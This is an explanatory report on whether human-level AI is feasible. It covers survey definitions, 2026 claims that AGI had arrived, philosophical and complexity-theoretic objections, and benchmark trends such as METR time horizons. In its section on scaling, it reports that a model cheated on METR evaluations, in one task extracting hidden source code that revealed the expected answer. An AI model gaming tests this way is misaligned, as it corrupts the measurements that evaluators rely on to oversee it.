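# Whether human-level AI will be built by any known path, and who can judge its feasibility

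## What is being asked when people ask whether human-level AI is feasible?

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work at least as well as people can. The field has had this goal since its founding proposal of 1955, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Companies now invest enormous sums on the premise that the goal is near. Yet nobody has laid out a complete path that all experts accept, and no profession is clearly qualified to say whether or when human-level AI will arrive.

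"Feasible" covers four questions: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, whether anyone knows a path to it (a sequence of technical steps that someone could write down and that would lead to it), whether anyone will build it, and when.

The answers constrain one another only loosely. A forecaster who names a date has accepted that human-level AI is possible and that somebody will build it, but she may be extending a trend without knowing which inventions will continue it. A laboratory may be able to build a system and choose not to. The largest surveys of AI researchers separate ability from choice. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, and to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to.

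Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks AGI is possible but rejects a known path to it. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he thinks that AGI could bring about the revolution developers have promised, but that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, probably never will. He favours hybrid designs with specialised parts, but this is a research direction and far from a list of steps.

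An older survey suggests that Marcus is not alone in combining these views. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. When asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 32.5% ticked methods "currently completely unknown". Only 4.1% said that the probability of such a machine would never reach 50%. These figures are rough evidence. Respondents could tick several approaches, so those who ticked unknown methods had not necessarily ruled out known ones, and 17.8% ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.1%. The survey also predates today's language models. Still, many of these experts evidently thought the goal was reachable but expected that some of the methods had yet to be invented.

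### What counts as reaching it

Surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which two groups of researchers have defined differently. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, uses the stricter definition. In its 2023 survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The group's first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same standard.

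Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI is much less demanding than AI Impacts'. Their HLMI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so it doesn't have to do every task, outperform people or meet any condition on cost. A machine that matched the ordinary accountant, lawyer, programmer and most other professionals would qualify even if it were expensive and very bad at the remaining professions. Under AI Impacts' wording, a single task that people still did better would disqualify it. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people work.

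AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two sound very close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much.

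Secondary accounts confuse these targets. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe HLMI correctly in the summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then checked by people. In a later chapter, however, they attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the AI Impacts figures. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although survey respondents were told to disregard adoption. A reader who took the 2047 date from that chapter would think it referred to a typical human's performance in most professions, when researchers had given it for a much harder target.

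OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set its target in economic terms. Its founding charter defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues describe the standard as performance at or above human level, and point out that the definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most".

Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often make this measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI could in principle be transformative without matching people at everything, for instance by automating only scientific research. A human-level system could also fail to be transformative if it stayed inside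 the company that made it or cost too much to run.

For this reason Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

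### How present systems are made

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The first stage of building one is pre-training. A computer feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that predicting words well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

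The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers can be scored, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Training then adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to success more likely. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that a model with better pre-training makes fewer mistakes at this stage and so learns faster. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as the product of years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend).

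"Architecture" means the basic design of an AI system, including its components, how they connect and how the system learns. Most language models share a design built around "attention", a mechanism that weights earlier words by how much they matter for the next one. "Scaling" means keeping that kind of design but using more computing power, more data and a bigger network. When Marcus says that scaling will not be enough, he means that the architecture has to change. That dispute belongs in the discussion of proposed paths.

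The same model can get very different test scores depending on the software around it, which engineers call a harness. In ordinary use, the numbers that make up a model no longer change, so what it works out during a long task survives only if the harness keeps it. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what it carries over from one step to the next, and what happens when a conversation grows too long.

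### Uneven ability

Researchers call the abilities of present AI systems "jagged" because a system that is good at advanced mathematics may still struggle to move a music collection from one service to another, while a person who is good at advanced mathematics can usually do both. Brockman describes OpenAI's own models this way, calling them superhuman at writing code but conceding that they still have trouble with some very basic human tasks. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had to supervise GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, for three hours while it moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify.

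Some of the unevenness comes from the way people test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's confusion when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly on a set of puzzle games. The score tripled when OpenAI's engineers switched to a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, so a good part of the apparent gap in ability came from the model's limited memory in the original test.

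Other gaps look more stubborn. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The same issue called AI systems remarkably bad at writing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, contrasted the mathematical result with AI's limits in the physical world. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.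 One reply was that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training first. That is a fair point about how quickly people learn, but it doesn't address the lack of a robot comparable to a child.

"Human-level" is an awkward phrase because a system's abilities are uneven, so no single level describes them. Musser's article separates generality from degree of ability: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. His conclusion is defensible given how he uses the term, but that usage makes AGI a far lower bar than human-level AI.

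### Whether it has already arrived

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved. Fortune (2026) noted that he was answering an unusual question, whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to $1 billion in value. Huang added that the company need not stay worth that much, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

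The claim was made again in September, without even that definition. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Huang posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

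The strongest exhibit for Astra was its result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the benchmark's release, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that makes the test, gives the results under two set-ups:

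| Set-up | What the software keeps between steps | Astra's best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every company's models | Only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter harness, using features that OpenAI designed | The model's hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The higher number was repeated most widely, often beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this comparison mixes the two set-ups, and that with the same set-up the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large jump between two successive models.

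Which score matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether a machine can do these puzzles at all can reasonably use the 99.9% score, since the harness is also software and no person helped. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Even so, Astra in the adapter set-up used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not.

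The foundation nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the puzzles test only a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

Marcus rejects the claim outright. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and asked whether the head of Nvidia had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have that incentive, which is a reason to check his claim but does not refute it. Marcus's deeper argument, which he and his co-authors made before Astra's release, is that performance on individual tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus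 accuses those who say otherwise of redefining the term.

That argument needs some account of what would be sufficient, and Marcus has offered one. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The variety addresses the worry about narrow skill, but one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any educated adult could do. Forrester's analysts complain that several of the ten describe superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human. They have a point, because a system could fail Marcus's test and still do most people's jobs.

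By November the argument had moved from human-level AI to superintelligence. After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post neither named the model nor presented specific evidence.

Whether these claims hold depends on the written definition used. AI Impacts' HLMI has not arrived, because it requires machines to do every task, and LeCun gives examples of tasks they can't yet do. Transformative AI has not arrived either. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates, and he sees no rise in those rates near the size that transformative AI would imply. Müller and Bostrom's standard and the OpenAI charter's are harder to judge, because they require AI to handle "most" professions or "most"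 paid work, and test scores don't measure what share of either a system could take over. LeCun's robot examples matter less for these two standards, since a machine confined to a computer could perhaps do the work of most professions without ever learning to drive.

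## Is human-level AI possible in principle?

Marcus and Huang disagree about how near human-level AI is, but neither doubts that somebody could build it. The usual argument that it is possible is an existence proof based on the human brain. The brain already produces human-level intelligence, so no law of nature forbids it. If the brain works by ordinary physical processes, other physical systems could presumably do the same work. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it.

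The brain's existence doesn't by itself prove that people can build an equivalent. The brain might rely on something that no artefact can replicate, or it might be too complicated for anyone to understand.

### Copying the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close these gaps by setting the argument out in premises. In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "emulation" means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

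1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have.

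By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts and their interactions follow laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine, so it would be odd if the brain were not. He supports the second premise with the claim that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and with the steady growth of biological knowledge. The third premise is close to true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

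Someone could reject the first premise by holding that the mind is partly non-physical and that the non-physical part affects behaviour in ways no artefact could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for non-physical accounts of consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this much stronger view. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which combines two claims. The first is that a close enough simulation could exist, which present physics supports. The second is that people will learn enough about the brain to write it. This is uncertain because it depends on future neuroscience, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Only the first claim is needed to show that human-level AI is possible in principle.

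### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers' other argument is based on evolution and doesn't involve copying anything. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without miracles or foresight. Since engineers can plan ahead, he argues, they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that this can mean two things. The first is that engineers might rerun the search itself, breeding simulated creatures by variation and selection on very fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in the animal kingdom at any time, many of them in insects. They calculated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. (Their own inputs seem to multiply out to a low end nearer 10³⁴,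 which would require even more computing power.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they judged that even another century of progress at the historical rate would not close the gap.

Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than nature did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would make the search more efficient by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, and they doubted that the gain would be enough.

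The alternative is to treat evolution only as evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process found a workable design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare, and engineers may find one by a different method. This argument doesn't depend on having enough computing power to rerun evolution, but it requires an independent reason to think that engineers can solve problems that were not very hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who is optimistic enough about engineers no longer needs evolution as a premise.

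### Luck that observers cannot see

Both versions depend on the assumption that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the evolution of intelligence on Earth, the one planet anyone has examined closely, is almost no evidence for this, even though it seems like natural support.

Suppose that brains improve along a smooth path and most planets with life eventually produce something like people. Or suppose that workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces one. In both cases, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because planets where evolution failed have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for making an observation guarantee part of what the observer sees.

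The existence proof still holds despite this objection, since even an absurdly lucky accident shows that human-level intelligence can exist. But the objection weakens the inference that, because such intelligence exists, people could find a way to build it with a reasonable amount of work.

The severity of this problem depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. One of them, who knows this, learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all observers of the relevant kind. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred after tails, so she should put the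 probability of heads at 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That made tails a hundred times likelier than heads before she learned where she was, so the two effects cancel and she should think heads and tails equally likely.

Applying the Self-Indication Assumption to evolution fully rescues the argument. Far more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily, so the assumption multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰, more than any fossil evidence could offset. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives even the slightest initial chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of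 it.

Without that assumption, one has to look for facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Observers will always find that each necessary step happened once among their own ancestors, but not necessarily that it happened again in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of humans. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food. So the evolution from primitive nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not a freak accident.

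This evidence doesn't cover the first or last steps in the evolution of human-level intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, by Shulman and Bostrom's account, and no other living species has reached the human level. The lack of another such species is less significant than it might be, because humans have taken over the niche and all the other hominids are extinct.

The timing of evolution is another clue. If burglars have one hour to pick several locks, and we hear only about those who succeed, the really hard locks will all have taken about the same time, however hard they were, and the time left over will be about as long as each of them took. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to the Earth, counting as a "hard step" any development that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The Earth has perhaps a billion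 habitable years left out of roughly 5.5 billion, so there were probably only a few such steps. Hanson calculated that with seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

That is useful for limiting the number of hard steps, but it doesn't show how hard each one was. A single step could still have been extremely improbable. Carter himself used the timing to argue that intelligent life is probably rare.

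Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection they examine is either wholly or moderately defused, depending on which assumption one accepts. I would stress that it is only moderately defused on the less convenient assumption.

The evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but it could still have been extremely hard.

### Rules, Gödel's theorem and the Chinese Room

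The classic philosophical objections predate today's AI systems, and each is narrower than people often assume. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill doesn't consist in following explicit rules. A good driver or chess player responds to a situation without consulting a list of rules, and usually couldn't write one. This was a serious objection to programming intelligence by hand, a method that Chalmers also doubted would succeed. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. The language models described earlier are closer to such a network. The software that runs them follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody wrote rules for skills such as telling a joke.

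J. R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1994 instead used mathematics to argue that a human mind can't be equivalent to a computer program. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argued that a program is such a set of rules, and that a mathematician's mind is not, because she can apparently see that the statement is true.

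The weak point is the claim that she can "apparently see" that the statement is true. She can tell this only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about a set of rules complicated enough to match a whole human mind. People also contradict themselves, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies to them in the required way. Chalmers instead replies that human-level AI would remain possible even if Penrose were right. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can follow, so engineers might build a different sort of machine that exploits the same processes.

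John Searle's 1980 objection concerns understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rulebook to produce answers that a native speaker might have written. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

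Philosophers still argue about that conclusion, but Searle assumes that the room gives good answers. This report defines human-level AI by the work a system can do, so a machine that cured diseases and ran companies would qualify even if it had no inner understanding. Searle's argument is important for deciding whether such a machine would have a mind, but it has little bearing on whether one could exist.

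### Can anyone obtain the model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more recent case against human-level AI in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) restates the case and answers critics. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so their argument does not depend on a non-physical mind. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that human intelligence arises from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, which mathematics can model only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program will reproduce human intelligence.

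They call the problem "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across many cases at once. They borrow a bet from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one player who keeps betting will typically lose about 5% a round, since the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is roughly 0.949.

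Machine learning has a related difficulty. The standard theory guarantees that a network trained on past examples will give good results on new ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing the distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

They reply to the emulation argument that simulating a brain would require its equations, the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, and the environment with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these or could measure them. They expressly do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable to someone who knew its equations and starting state. This is a large concession, because it means that their "impossible" refers to what people can find out, which does not rule out the physical possibility that Chalmers needs.

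Even the claim about what people can find out looks too strong. Chalmers' emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, not the path of every particle. A person goes on thinking even though her particles are in constant upheaval. Landgrebe and Smith observe that drugs and brain disease disrupt thought by disturbing only part of the system. This shows that some details matter, but it doesn't show that individual particles do.

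A system can also work without a guarantee that it will. People, too, learn from the past and are surprised by the future. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain copes with novel situations without preparation, which is what they call intelligence. Since they are materialists, this means that a physical system does so without first solving the mathematics of complex systems. To show that no computer could, they need the further premise that a machine must model a human being in order to do human work, but aircraft fly without modelling birds.

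Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built from constantly renewed material, which developers can't train on, will show machines failing on sequences absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar puzzle games counts against the broad form of this prediction, although those games are much more constrained than the open world they have in mind. Their criticism of other tests is better supported. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. But as Landgrebe and Smith admit, a faulty test can't show that machines lack the ability being tested.

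### A proof that learning is intractable

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They answer, correctly, that training may not find the right settings even if they exist. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's proof that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast in every case as they grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But the result concerns the worst case. The cases that arise in practice can be much easier, and companies routinely train networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

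van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply this branch of mathematics to human-level AI itself. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a machine could think in principle. What they claim to prove is that nobody can feasibly build one by learning from data.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, below some fixed size, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, random guessing succeeds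 1% of the time, and her program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. She doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

The proof that Dr. Ingenia can't do this efficiently is by contradiction. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. As in her task, the solver receives examples with answers, in this case inputs labelled 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does appreciably better than guessing, and must decide which is true. Work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the labelled inputs several times, keep the best resulting program and test it on fresh inputs. A perfect program would have to exist if this one beat chance, and could not exist otherwise.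 The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so it can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that the impressive systems of today are "decoys".

In the story about Dr. Ingenia, the examples are records of human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any distribution that a computer could sample efficiently. The contradiction arises only if her method works on all of these distributions, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour.

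In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) identifies this as the central flaw. He argues that if the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable, because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. But neural networks did learn to classify ImageNet. The same reasoning would also make learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones intractable, when it is easy.

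Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example. Photographs also have regularities, which suit some network designs particularly well. A learning method only has to work on data with this kind of structure. Some distributions are unlearnable, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to hide its inputs, but nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar that would matter.

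Guerzhoy is not persuaded by the possible reply that human behaviour does include arbitrary functions because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. If the data include the written working, learning may become much easier. If they leave it out, the task becomes artificial, like predicting a coded message without ever seeing the key.

Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-level AI. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, so the theorem doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which doesn't exist. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable in a reasonable time either, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

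Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to systems that learn by imitating people. A system trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for solving the problem, whether or not it solves it as a person would. Chess programs became better than people without playing like them.

### Cost, difficulty and date

Van Rooij and colleagues are right, whether or not their theorem holds, that something possible in principle may not be practical. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "possible in principle bakes no bread". A simulated brain might think as well as the original but need the output of a power station. Such a machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but would fail AI Impacts' condition on cost.

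The arguments that human-level AI is possible also don't show how hard it would be to build. Chalmers conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard and that periods of disappointment had followed the pioneers' optimism, though many of their predictions had not looked unreasonable at the time. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He based these estimates on his reading of the field's history, since the premises of his argument don't imply any date.

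Moravec's comparison with flight has the same limitation. Birds had flown throughout human history before the Wright brothers took off in 1903. Someone in 1700 who concluded from birds that a flying machine was possible would have been right, but would have needed to know about engines and wings to say anything useful about when one would be built.

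## Which paths to human-level AI have been proposed, and does any reach the end?

No proposed path to human-level AI is complete. The main proposals are to scale present systems, to add a few discoveries to them, to replace their architecture, to copy a human brain, and to let AI systems do the remaining research. Researchers can describe the first steps of each in detail and have already made a lot of progress on some. But each has at least one step that nobody knows how to take, or that may not produce the result its backers expect.

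### Scaling present systems

Scaling means repeatedly training the same kind of network with more computing power and data, and giving it tools. The main reason to expect this to work is a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They measured a network's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next word, and found that it was proportional to C to the power of −0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Multiplying the computing power by ten therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Companies have kept paying for these small reductions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

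The regularity concerns only prediction error. Nobody has a similar law for how well a model designs an experiment or runs a firm, so the argument for scaling also relies on test scores. These have risen very quickly, and not only on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | about 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | over 86% (several models, 2024) |
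| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level academic questions | about 8% (OpenAI's o1) | 37% (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The exam scores come from Sarma and colleagues, and the index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch jointly estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models to compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a slowdown by the time of Astra. The scale is arbitrary, though, and no point on it marks human-level AI.

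METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit, which is easier to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating how long a task takes a person to the system's chance of success. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so it succeeded roughly half the time at tasks that take an expert that long. This doesn't mean that o3 worked for 110 minutes or that it could replace an expert for that long.

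Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026, less than a year after o3's release. At the earlier rate, going from 110 minutes to 16 hours would have taken 22 months. The comparison is rough because METR had changed some of its tasks in between, but more recent estimates also put the doubling time near four months.

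The measure stopped working well at 16 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a small change in the fit can move the crossing by many hours.

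The human times are also uncertain. In March METR suggested that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out no cut or one as large as 60%. The estimated horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. When METR evaluated it in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

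Even a perfect measurement would cover only part of human work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making actual coffee was about two minutes.

### Where scaling may fall short

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff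 asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This weakness plausibly comes from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times an hour, but the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear, and experts may still disagree about it. More computing power doesn't obviously solve that problem, though it might if skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to score. The new tasks mainly test whether it does.

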